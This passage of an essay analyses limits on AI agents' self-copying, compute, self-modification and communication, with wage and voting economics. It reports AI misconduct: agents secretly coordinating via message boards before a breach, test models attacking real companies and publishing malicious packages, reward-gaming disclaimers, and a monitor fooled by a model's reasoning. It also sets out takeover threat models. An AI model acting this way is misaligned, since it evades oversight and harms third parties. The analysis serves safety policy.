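OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated and had tested their sandboxes, but a test can cover only the routes its designers think of. Before the attack, OpenAI already had evidence that its agents weren't isolated. An agent had left a note for others during a training run on 12 May, and an internal team noticed message-board activity later that month. Maintenance in early July cleared the board, but the leaders handling that work didn't know how significant it was, and agents had set up another by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that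 the company failed to act on several such signs.

The incident gives some support to both sides of the argument about fixed properties. The agents could communicate only because of how people had set up their environment, so communication wasn't an unavoidable result of being software. But the operator had tried to prevent it, and capable agents found a way anyway. OpenAI believes the tendency began with training on tasks where agents were supposed to work together, then spread to tasks where they weren't. If so, making agents better at authorised teamwork may also make them more likely to attempt unauthorised teamwork.

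A text-only rule wouldn't have prevented the attack. At most, it would have kept the messages readable, which they already were, though many were strings of capitals and abbreviations. Readable records helped the investigators reconstruct events, but there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI later found that its existing monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which it hadn't been running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

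### Slower or capped exchange

An operator could cap the amount of data agents can send, which would make internal states and weights much less useful as channels without restricting written messages. A limit of 1 GB a day would make large models very slow to copy out and would allow only about 7,600 tokens' worth of uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B cache, but it would still leave room for plenty of text.

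A cap on how much data agents can send each other might hinder authorised teams only modestly, because they can often send less and do about as well. Some methods keep only 10 to 20 per cent of the positions in a cache, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes sending the states of a single layer. Zhang and Emu cite work in which compressed caches matched or beat complete ones on several tests. Compression helps unauthorised teams just as much, so the cap would have to be tighter than the size of an ordinary cache suggests.

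To restrict text, an operator would have to limit the number of messages. The agents on the July board each posted about 58 messages and files on average over five days. That wouldn't be unusual for an office worker, so a cap based on how much one person writes would hardly have affected the average agent. A cap on the whole group could have been effective, since no small team of people could keep up with 14,000 posts a day. But an operator can enforce either cap only on channels it knows about.

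Delaying messages between agents would give people or monitoring software time to step in. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a channel held every message for 30 minutes, staff could stop a dangerous one before another agent read it. The four-agent team in Zou and colleagues' experiment passes work on three times, so the delay would add an hour and a half to each question. That would be too slow for a programmer waiting for a diagram, but might be acceptable for research that runs overnight. An operator could reduce the waiting by delaying only messages between agents on different tasks, or only those that a monitor flags.

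### No contact between instances

In the table of test results, a lone Qwen3-8B agent answered 53 per cent of the medical questions correctly, compared with 75 per cent for a team using text. Isolation therefore seems to reduce accuracy considerably, but the team also produced about twice as many tokens, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) proposes a fairer comparison, in which the receiving agent reconsiders its answer with or without a message. The researchers count the answers that improve and subtract those that get worse. Zhang and Emu similarly compare a message from another agent with one that the receiver produces itself using the same amount of computation.

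When agents all have the same information, an operator can get some of the benefit of communication without letting them talk, either by giving one agent more time or by running several separately and having ordinary software choose the most common answer. Isolation can also make the result more trustworthy. Zhang and Emu describe earlier work in which communication led agents to agree with each other, which made their agreement weaker evidence that they were right. A company that uses one agent to check another's code has a similar reason to keep the checker from seeing the first agent's arguments.

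Isolation is a much bigger drawback when each agent knows something the others need. If one coding agent changes how a program stores dates while another is writing the calendar, the second needs to know about the change. A person could pass on the information, but in a project with hundreds of agents, that would take up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

Complete isolation is also hard to verify. An operator can plant a unique code word in one agent's files and search for it in everything the other agents read, but this detects only the channels that agents use during the test. Giving each agent separate copies of shared services removes more of the possible channels but requires extra hardware and maintenance.

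Most useful teamwork doesn't need contact between all of a company's agents. OpenAI trains and deploys agents that communicate about a shared task through a tool built for that purpose, whereas the agents in July had different tasks and no permission to collaborate. An operator could allow messages within a task and block them between tasks. The agents writing the date storage and the calendar could still work together, but neither could recruit a thousand agents working for other people.

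## What restrictions would change about the risks

Stopping agents from copying themselves prevents a disaster only if the disaster depends on self-copying. Accounts of how AI might overpower people rely on different properties. In some, an agent spreads until nobody can shut it down, or a huge number of copies act together. In others, AI improves faster than people can follow, or gradually comes to hold most of the world's resources. Removing the properties one at a time, and assuming at first that every restriction works perfectly, helps show which ones each account needs.

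### An agent that nobody can shut down

To survive a shutdown, an agent needs a working copy of itself on a machine its operator doesn't control. Either a ban on self-copying or a limit on the compute it can acquire would prevent this, so one still works if the other fails. Freezing the agent's weights and memory wouldn't help, because an unchanged copy on someone else's server is as hard to shut down as a modified one. Restricting communication between agents wouldn't help either, because the copy can keep running without it.

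People could help an agent get around both restrictions. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how AIs might recruit human allies through threats, deception or sincere promises. The allies could rent servers and buy property. Since everything would officially belong to people, the authorities might struggle to detect or respond to the danger. An ally could install an open-weight model immediately, but would first have to steal the weights of a closed one.

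Karnofsky also imagines AIs that stay on the company's servers and exploit security flaws to appear to be doing the company's work while they pursue something else. These agents don't need a copy elsewhere, although the company could still turn the servers off if it found out.

Enforcing the restrictions on every machine that can run a capable model would be intrusive. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including private computers, partly because hostile AIs may need close surveillance during the transition to advanced AI. To protect privacy, they suggest an AI inspector that examines a machine, reports whether it found a crime and then deletes its memories of the inspection.

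### How many copies operators could run

Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than people could still defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. He bases his estimate of their number on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes a model that can do any intellectual task a person could do from a computer, and that takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the computation that went into training could instead run the model for

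10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 317 million years. The developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compares to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies running at once depends on how quickly the hardware did the training. If training took a year, the same machines could run 317 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the machines must be faster and could run more than a billion. Both figures assume that running the model uses the hardware as efficiently as training it.

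The result also depends on how much compute each copy needs. Karnofsky uses a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure would reduce the total from 317 million copies to 32 million. But he notes that using her central assumptions throughout would give a higher total than his.

The research organisation Epoch AI made a similar estimate for GPT-5, which it calculated could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day on the hardware OpenAI had in 2025. If a person thinks through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in a working day, that output matches 80 million people. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than that to do a day's worth of human programming, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million, for only the tasks that the model can do.

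The method closest to Karnofsky's divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch gets only about 100,000 workers this way, assuming a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each worker would raise this to about 1.2 million.

Forecasts for the next few years are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 per cent of the company's compute. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it.

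All these estimates are for copies made by operators. Companies would start these instances to make money, so a ban on self-copying would not reduce their number. A limit on what agents can acquire for themselves would stop agents from adding more, but only a limit on operators would reduce the total.

If operators did run only a few AIs, self-copying would matter much more. Karnofsky considers a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available hardware. A single AI could then break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, earn money and rent more, with little competition for the hardware. A ban on self-copying is therefore most valuable alongside a limit on operator copying. Without that limit, the ban would prevent only a few extra copies when operators already run millions.

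Limits on communication affect this account more directly, because it depends on the copies working together. Without messages between tasks, agents would find it hard to divide up an attack as they did in the Hugging Face incident. But copies of one model may make the same choice when they face the same situation, even if they can't communicate.

### Faster research by ordinary means

In the classic account of runaway improvement, an agent repeatedly rewrites itself before anyone notices. A ban on self-modification would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent a company from using AI to build better AI. There is now some outside evidence of how much using AI this way speeds up research.

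METR spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant. Staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

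Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the redacted details could help other developers go faster. He also notes that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

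Doubling the speed of research progress doesn't make it runaway, and people still direct the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The acceleration didn't require any agent to copy or modify itself, so only a limit on the company's own research, such as a cap on compute for experiments, would slow it.

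### Resources taken and resources given

Karnofsky suggests that a large population of AIs could earn enough to create a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. An agent that can't obtain compute can't turn its profits into more instances of itself. It could still pay allies or buy property, unless its operator also stopped it from holding money. A ban on self-copying would also slow the growth of the agent's wealth, because the wealth of a single instance that makes a steady profit grows linearly instead of exponentially.

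Restrictions on what agents can do for themselves don't stop people from giving them power, so agents may not need to take much of it. In the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely, it is mostly people who make AIs numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. They involve AIs in company decisions and may give them control of robots or military drones. The AIs mostly behave well until they have a good chance of overpowering everyone.

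The table shows how each account would change if a single restriction worked perfectly. Runaway improvement and resource accumulation have two rows each, because the restrictions would affect the versions that depend on agents differently from those that depend on people.

| Account | No self-copying | No self-modification | No compute beyond the allotment | Little communication between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
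| An agent nobody can shut down | Collapses, unless people copy it | Survives | Collapses, unless people provide machines | Survives |
| A large population acting together | Survives, because operators start the copies | Survives | Survives at the size operators choose | Slows, because agents can't easily divide up work |
| One agent repeatedly rewriting itself | Slows, because it can't test changes on copies | Collapses | Slows | Survives |
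| AI speeding up a company's research | Survives | Survives | Survives, unless the limit covers the company | May slow, if people have to pass on results |
| Agents gathering resources | Slows | Survives | Slows, and collapses if they can't hold money either | Survives |
| People handing resources to agents | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

### Harm that needs none of the four properties

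All four restrictions together would do little to reduce some serious risks, including misuse by people. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had disrupted an espionage campaign that used Claude, and that the company called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. When people choose the targets and start the sessions, the agent doesn't have to copy itself or acquire compute. The company can close these people's accounts only after it detects the misuse.

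Bad advice can also do a lot of harm when a model has many users. Epoch estimates that ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. If one in a million contained the same dangerous medical mistake, the mistake would go out around 4,000 times a day. Freezing the weights wouldn't help, and it would continue until the operator corrected it.

A single very capable instance could be dangerous too. Karnofsky summarises Bostrom's idea of an AI with "cognitive superpowers", which might manipulate people or develop weapons that no human could. Limits on copying and hardware could slow this work but wouldn't remove the ability to do it. Today's models are far less capable than such an AI, yet single instances have already broken into the systems of real companies.

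### A limit intended and a limit verified

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models attacked three organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew.

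Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and got into a database. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to access a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to explain that the models hadn't "escaped", because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests online.

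Anthropic had intended to keep the tests offline, but a network connection was open, and a sentence in the prompt could not close it. The company acknowledged that it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked every possible connection beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed the attack.

Even checking for incidents afterwards was difficult. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also hired METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, according to The Straits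 Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify the sandbox before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. It also asks that prompts tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it can't.

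The "collapses" entries in the table hold only if the limits work as intended. An open connection like this one could let an agent look for machines beyond its allotment. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out. The tests also ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so there would still have been a separate barrier to self-copying.

### What copying lets people check

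Anthropic could study these incidents closely because it could rerun the same models from any point in the record. In July it had cited as an encouraging sign that the research model stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so the original result may just have been luck.

Replays can also help show why a model acted as it did. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. When researchers edited the record to include stronger signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge this, but its actions hardly changed. It reliably gave up its original plan only when they told it outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 per cent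 of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when placed three turns earlier.

These comparisons are useful because each run starts from the same state and differs only in what the researchers change. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, expects copies of human minds to help social science for the same reason. To find out whether meditation works, someone could have one copy of themselves meditate for several years and compare it with a copy that didn't.

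Saved copies also let developers undo mistakes. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the training tasks.

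Before releasing a model, a developer can test one copy and then give customers other copies made from the same file. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, which limits what the test shows. Copying makes tests easy to repeat, but developers still have to think of the right ones, and none of Anthropic's earlier tests had revealed misbehaviour this severe.

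A system that nobody can copy, such as one of Hinton's mortal computers, would be much harder to examine. Suppose it does something dangerous in one task in 1,000. Testers would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. They could run all the trials at the same time if they had copies, but running ten-hour tasks on a single machine would take almost three and a half years, and the machine would change as it learned.

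These safety benefits depend only on operators being able to copy models, so developers could ban self-copying without losing any of them.

### Faults that every copy shares

If tests on one copy apply to the others, the others also share its faults. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four instances ran separately and had no contact with one another, yet all of them attacked the same company and continued after recognising that the company was real. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a few companies each running a million copies of their best models. He says this would leave "basically 10 minds" to decide almost everything.

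Shared faults make copies less useful for checking each other's work. Suppose two reviewers each miss one dangerous change in ten. Both will miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but could miss one in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. A different model may be a better second reviewer, but it can still make related mistakes if it relies on the first model's account of events. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the claim, in the model's written reasoning, that the internet was simulated.

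Once a developer has corrected a fault, it can replace every copy on its own servers, but copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines will keep the fault until their owners install the new version.

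## What restrictions would change about wages, ownership and political power

When a company can start as many instances of a model as it likes, the instances compete for work with people and with each other. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how copying workers would affect wages. His essay is about uploaded human minds, but the argument applies to any worker that is cheap to copy.

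### Why free copying lowers wages

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more minds like hers exist. If someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she might agree as long as she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends largely on what it can earn. The copy could even start in debt for its computer and body if its wages would cover the repayments and leave enough to live on. It already knows contract law, so it can begin work immediately.

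Each extra uploaded lawyer lowers the wage slightly, and copying continues until the wage is close to the lowest that any uploaded lawyer will accept. Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but the few who agreed could fill the profession unless they conspired to keep wages up. There would then be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones would have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working would be copies of one person.

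If a company owns the worker, as with an AI model, the lowest wage the worker would accept no longer matters. The company gains from running another copy whenever that copy earns more than it costs to run, so competition between companies drives the wage down to the cost of running one more copy.

Hanson expects wages to fall more slowly in jobs that new workers have to learn largely from colleagues, and in creative work, where a large family of copies may lack the necessary variety of ideas. He also expects cleaners to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack ordinary bodies.

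Shulman and Bostrom apply the result to the whole economy. If manufacturers keep producing digital minds until another one would earn only what it costs, wages could fall towards the cost of keeping a machine running. That might not cover a person's food and housing. Older digital minds might not earn enough to keep running either, since a newer one could do more valuable work on the same hardware.

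Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He counts AI systems that show enough visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. In his median projection, most are virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters, which would put less pressure on wages than the same number of AI programmers. His less likely, high-growth scenarios include far more replacements for office workers. He thinks demand will limit the numbers more than computing power will.

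People's wages might not fall as far as Hanson's argument suggests. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all the work that people do, given enough compute. In the simplest version, total output is eventually

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replicate all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. A person whose work would take *c* units to replicate earns *Ac*, because employing them frees that compute for something else.

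Restrepo finds that wages would on average be higher than before such AI existed. But they would stop rising while the economy kept growing, and labour's share of income, *H*/(*Q* + *H*), would shrink towards zero. If *Q* were nine times *H*, workers would receive a tenth of all income. A limit on total compute could stop their share from shrinking, but it would also stop growth, because output in this model grows only as fast as compute.

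Hanson and Restrepo both link wages to the cost of a machine that could do the same work, but they make different assumptions about that cost. In Hanson's growth model, presented in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages rise at first because machines make people more productive at the jobs they still do. Once machines take over most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. In Restrepo's model, there is always another worthwhile use for compute, so its price settles at a fixed level, and wages do too.

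### What a cap would do

To affect wages, a restriction has to limit operator copying, not just self-copying.

Suppose that the hourly wage for some kind of work is 100 − *N* dollars, where *N* is the number of workers in thousands, and that a copy costs $10 an hour to run. With unrestricted copying, companies add copies until *N* = 90 and the wage is $10. If the government caps the number of copies at 40,000, the wage is $60. Each copy then earns $50 an hour more than it costs to run, for a total of $2 million an hour. Economists call this extra income a rent.

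The cap also leaves valuable work undone. The first copy above the cap could do almost $60 worth of work an hour for $10, and the gain shrinks to zero by the 90,000th. The average gain is $25, so keeping out 50,000 copies loses

50,000 × $25 = $1.25 million an hour.

Employers lose even more, because they also pay the $2 million rent. Altogether they are $3.25 million an hour worse off than under free copying.

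Under the cap, people who do the same work also earn $60 an hour instead of $10. If there are 1,000 of them, few enough to leave the totals roughly unchanged, their combined pay rises by $50,000 an hour, which is small compared with the loss of $1.25 million. Hanson argues that politicians who feel they have to act should tax uploads and their copies rather than forbid them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. In the example, a tax of $1 an hour on each copy would raise about $89,000 an hour, enough to bring all 1,000 people back up to $60, and would reduce output by only $500.

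| Policy | Workers | Hourly wage | Rent or tax revenue per hour | Lost output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | 90,000 | $10 | None | None |
| Tax of $1 an hour per copy | 89,000 | $11 | $89,000 | $500 |
| Tax of $20 an hour per copy | 70,000 | $30 | $1.4 million | $200,000 |
| One company owns every copy and maximises profit | 45,000 | $55 | $2.03 million | $1.01 million |
| Cap of 40,000 | 40,000 | $60 | $2 million | $1.25 million |

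A tax works only if the government can identify who has lost out and chooses to pay them. Hanson admits that political systems have often failed to make such deals. He also points out that if uploads count as people, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich, since each copy would have less than the average human.

The case for a cap is stronger if people value having work as well as the income from it, or if the cap also reduces the risk of a large population of AIs acting together. If it does reduce that risk, the $1.25 million an hour is partly the price of safety. The example can't show whether safety is worth that price, but it does show that protecting wages is a weak reason for a cap if a government can tax and compensate workers instead.

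### Who collects the rent

The $2 million an hour goes to whoever controls the 40,000 permitted places. If the government gives the licences away, developers keep the money. Competing developers earn nothing above their running costs when copying is unrestricted, so they might welcome a cap. A developer with no competitors would limit copying to 45,000 to maximise its profit, so the cap would cost it only $25,000 an hour.

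If the government auctioned the licences instead, developers would pay up to $50 an hour for each, and most of the rent would go to the public. But a government that came to depend on this income might issue however many licences raised the most money, even if issuing fewer were safer.

The AI could keep the rent only if the law let it own money. Each copy would then have $50 an hour left after paying for its hardware. Hanson expects some families of copies would formally agree on how many more to make, to keep their price up. Copies that kept their earnings could also reinvest them in hardware the cap didn't cover.

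If AIs had the right to sell their own skills, any instance could sell a copy of itself containing everything the developer paid to train. The seller would keep the whole price, while the developer and all the other instances would share the loss. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that society may need to limit such sales so that companies still have a reason to invest in training.

A customer who obtained a closed model's weights could offer the model's work for little more than its running cost, and the developer would then struggle to recover what it spent on training. Developers of closed models already restrict copying for this reason, and would do so even if no agent had ever tried to copy itself. Hanson expects the owners of well-trained uploads, like software companies, to charge much more than their running costs.

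Hardware locks could extend a developer's control to machines it doesn't own. The effect on prices would depend on what other models people could use. Suppose an open-weight model could do the same work but needed more compute and cost $25 an hour to run. Few customers would pay much more than $25 for the locked model, even if its developer wanted to charge $55. A law that allowed capable models to run only on locked hardware would remove that competition if just a few companies could supply the hardware. The law might still make people safer, since anyone can copy an open-weight model. Regulators could preserve some of that competition by requiring the chips to accept any developer's approved models on the same terms.

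Ownership also matters because a fall in wages doesn't have to make people poor. Hanson expects total wealth to rise, so people who own shares in the companies that finance copying could stop working and still get richer. *What the Future Holds*, a blog post that puts his views in plainer English, describes a future in which intelligent machines earn only enough to subsist while humans live well above that level. Someone whose only asset is their ability to work would benefit little from this. Hanson suggests that people could trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in investment funds, but they would have to do so before wages fell.

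### The sterile-seed precedent

Farmers and seed companies have already argued about an engineered limit on copying. In 1998 Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton-seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make crops produce sterile seeds. Farmers who saved part of their harvest for replanting would have had to buy new seed every year. Opponents called the technology "Terminator" and saw it as a transfer of power from farmers to seed companies. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in 1999 not to commercialise it.

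Supporters argued that sterile seeds would also help stop engineered genes from spreading into other fields. The same feature could therefore protect both the environment and the seller's income, much as a hardware lock could prevent an agent from copying itself and also prevent a customer from switching suppliers. Even if the safety argument for a lock is sincere, who should control the lock is a separate question.

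The comparison with saved seed is closest for open-weight models. A company that has downloaded one can keep running it without paying the developer again, and a rule requiring locked hardware would take that ability away. Customers of closed models have never had the weights, so they would notice little difference if a developer added a lock in its own data centre.

Even without sterile seeds, Monsanto used contracts and patents to stop farmers from saving and replanting its engineered seeds. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled against a farmer who had grown new crops of the company's patented soybeans without permission. Developers could likewise use licences and lawsuits, rather than special hardware, to control copying by people and companies. A licence might have no effect on an agent that had already copied itself to a stranger's server, so the safety argument for a technical lock is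 stronger than the commercial one.

### Votes for minds that can multiply

If digital minds ever have a good claim to political rights, copying will make it hard to give each of them a vote. In an election with 10 million human voters, someone could outvote them all by running slightly more than 10 million copies of a mind that reliably supports one party. If each copy cost $10 an hour to run, running them all for an hour on election day would cost about $100 million. Requiring copies to exist for a year before voting might not help, because copies that earned $10 an hour would cover their own costs while they waited.

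In a comment quoted in *robot rights rule* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo asks whether a sentient machine should lose the right to copy itself or the right to take part in democracy. Bostrom and Shulman similarly write that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

The rule could be changed so that a mind shares its vote with its copies, which Shulman and Bostrom suggest might also be fair for humans who could duplicate themselves. A mind that made 999 copies would then share one vote with them. Copying would bring no political advantage, but a copy that had lived separately for 20 years and disagreed with the original would still have only a thousandth of a vote.

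Each family of copies would have a fixed number of votes and a fixed public income, regardless of its size. Copies that grew apart from their family could apply to become independent, with votes and an income of their own, under a yearly quota. If the quota followed economic growth and there were 1,000 families, growth of 3 per cent would allow 30 new ones. The remaining applicants would have to stay in their families, perhaps against their will, so they would need legal protection from mistreatment by the other members.

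Limits on reproduction by digital minds may also be necessary to pay for public services. Suppose a government gives 300 million people $10,000 a year each. If 3 billion digital minds became entitled to equal payments and the budget stayed the same, each recipient would get about $909. That might be enough for a digital mind to live on, but not for a person. Paying people more would avoid this problem but would treat people and digital minds unequally, even if they had the same moral status.

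Bostrom and Shulman think that reproductive freedom would have to adapt to minds that can multiply quickly. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict billionaires' speech because their money gives them much more influence than other people. A government could issue a limited number of permits for new minds, or require whoever creates a mind to set aside enough money to support it. Bostrom and Shulman also consider limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that nobody has a reason to make them, though this would penalise the copies for something their creator did.

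Today's AI agents can't vote, but their owners can gain political power from them in other ways. Shiller points out that people's beliefs depend a lot on whom they talk to, so companies that make widely used digital minds could gain considerable influence over society. A ruler who relies on human police and soldiers has to keep enough of them loyal, but copies of one obedient AI could remove that need. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several parts of society jointly supervise any autonomous security or military forces.

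A cap on copies might limit this power or concentrate it. If 40 companies each held a licence for 1,000 copies, each would control only a small share of the total. If one government agency held all 40,000, there would still be fewer copies than under free copying, but the same people would control all of them. To prevent that, a cap would need rules about who may hold the licences and what the copies may do.

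### Hanson's objection

Hanson objects to strong limits on digital minds partly because he thinks such limits resemble slavery. Parents teach their young children but accept that each generation will grow up and change its culture. People who want digital minds to stay obedient and keep human values forever would deny them that freedom. *If Uploads Come First* also warns that treating uploads as property could be especially unwise, because societies are more violent when they keep groups separate. It recommends letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else.

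He also objects that limits would hold back growth. In recent writing, he predicts that world population will start to fall within a few decades and that innovation will then pause for a long time. He thinks the world's dominant culture is getting worse at sustaining itself, because there are too few competing cultures to replace its failing habits. If companies could create digital minds wherever it was profitable, and those minds could choose how to live, he expects their economy would grow much faster and competition would favour cultures that work.

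Shulman and Bostrom answer the first objection by asking what people would accept for themselves. They imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably restrict how often people used the machine, and few would call the restriction slavery. A limit on the number of copies can therefore be compatible with other freedoms, including the freedom to choose a job and keep the wages.

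Unrestricted copying could also make exploitation worse. If employers prefer workers who never complain, the most compliant mind will be copied most. Hanson expects competition to favour minds that will accept hard lives and low wages, though he thinks they would still value being alive. Bostrom and Shulman worry that copies of such a mind could form an enormous underclass, and argue that their consent wouldn't be enough to protect them. They also doubt that unregulated evolution would lead to good cultures, since it favours whatever reproduces fastest in the short run.

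A ban on self-copying may be harder to defend than a cap. If AI agents have interests of their own, a ban that applied only to them would still let their owners copy them without limit, with or without the agents' consent. Bostrom and Shulman include involuntary copying among the abuses from which digital minds might need protection. If the agents have no interests, neither the ban nor the copying harms them. Anyone who supports such a ban for safety reasons but thinks agents may have interests should therefore also consider limiting what owners can do.

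Developers could instead try to build minds that don't want to copy themselves. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations, but in their earlier paper they asked whether it is objectionable to design a mind to agree to its own restrictions. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to be obedient, even if the children grew up happy.

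The growth objection depends on how much people would gain from faster growth. In the wage example, the cap loses $1.25 million an hour out of a total benefit of $4.05 million, almost a third. Over time the loss could be greater if digital minds also made discoveries that raised everyone's output. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that keeps most of the growth, in which digital minds would receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. If digital minds made the world 10,000 times as rich, the human share would equal everything the world has today. But the arrangement would last only if the digital minds kept respecting the property of people they vastly outnumbered.

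Limits could also be temporary. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs may be owed compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety. Developers could save copies of early systems and compensate them once society has better protection against dangerous AI. This would allow safety to be addressed now and fair treatment later, but it would rely on a future government or company to provide the compensation.

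## Whether restrictions would last under competition

A promise to compensate AIs later is worth little if competition ends the restrictions first. Suppose one company has a person approve every new instance of its model and its rival doesn't. The rival can fill large orders faster, so customers switch, and the first company has to drop the approval step or lose business. This can happen even if neither company wants dangerous AI.

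*Self-Sovereign Agent* makes a strong case that restrictions on agents that earn money and copy themselves would fail. An agent that depends on one platform can lose its account or face new usage limits, so its developer has a commercial reason to spread it across several providers. Other people may release such agents as an experiment, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter those who are anonymous. The paper therefore concludes that central control "affects prevalence, not existence".

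But whether these agents survive can depend on how many there are. By the same paper's criterion, a group of agents persists if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days, and providers can find and remove 50 copies a day. A group of 400 would start 40 copies a day and die out, while a group of 600 would start 60 a day and grow. A restriction that most developers obey could therefore keep the total low enough for providers to shut down the remaining agents.

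AI can also make a restriction easier to avoid. Hatta (2026) describes an example in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. Copyleft licences let people change and share a program as long as they share their version on the same terms. Companies had a reason to comply because writing a replacement for a large program took years. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, used a coding agent to write a replacement in about five working days and released it under a looser licence. The original author objected, and it is still unsettled whether the licence change was legal. Agents could similarly make it easier for someone to build an unrestricted agent.

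### A game between two developers

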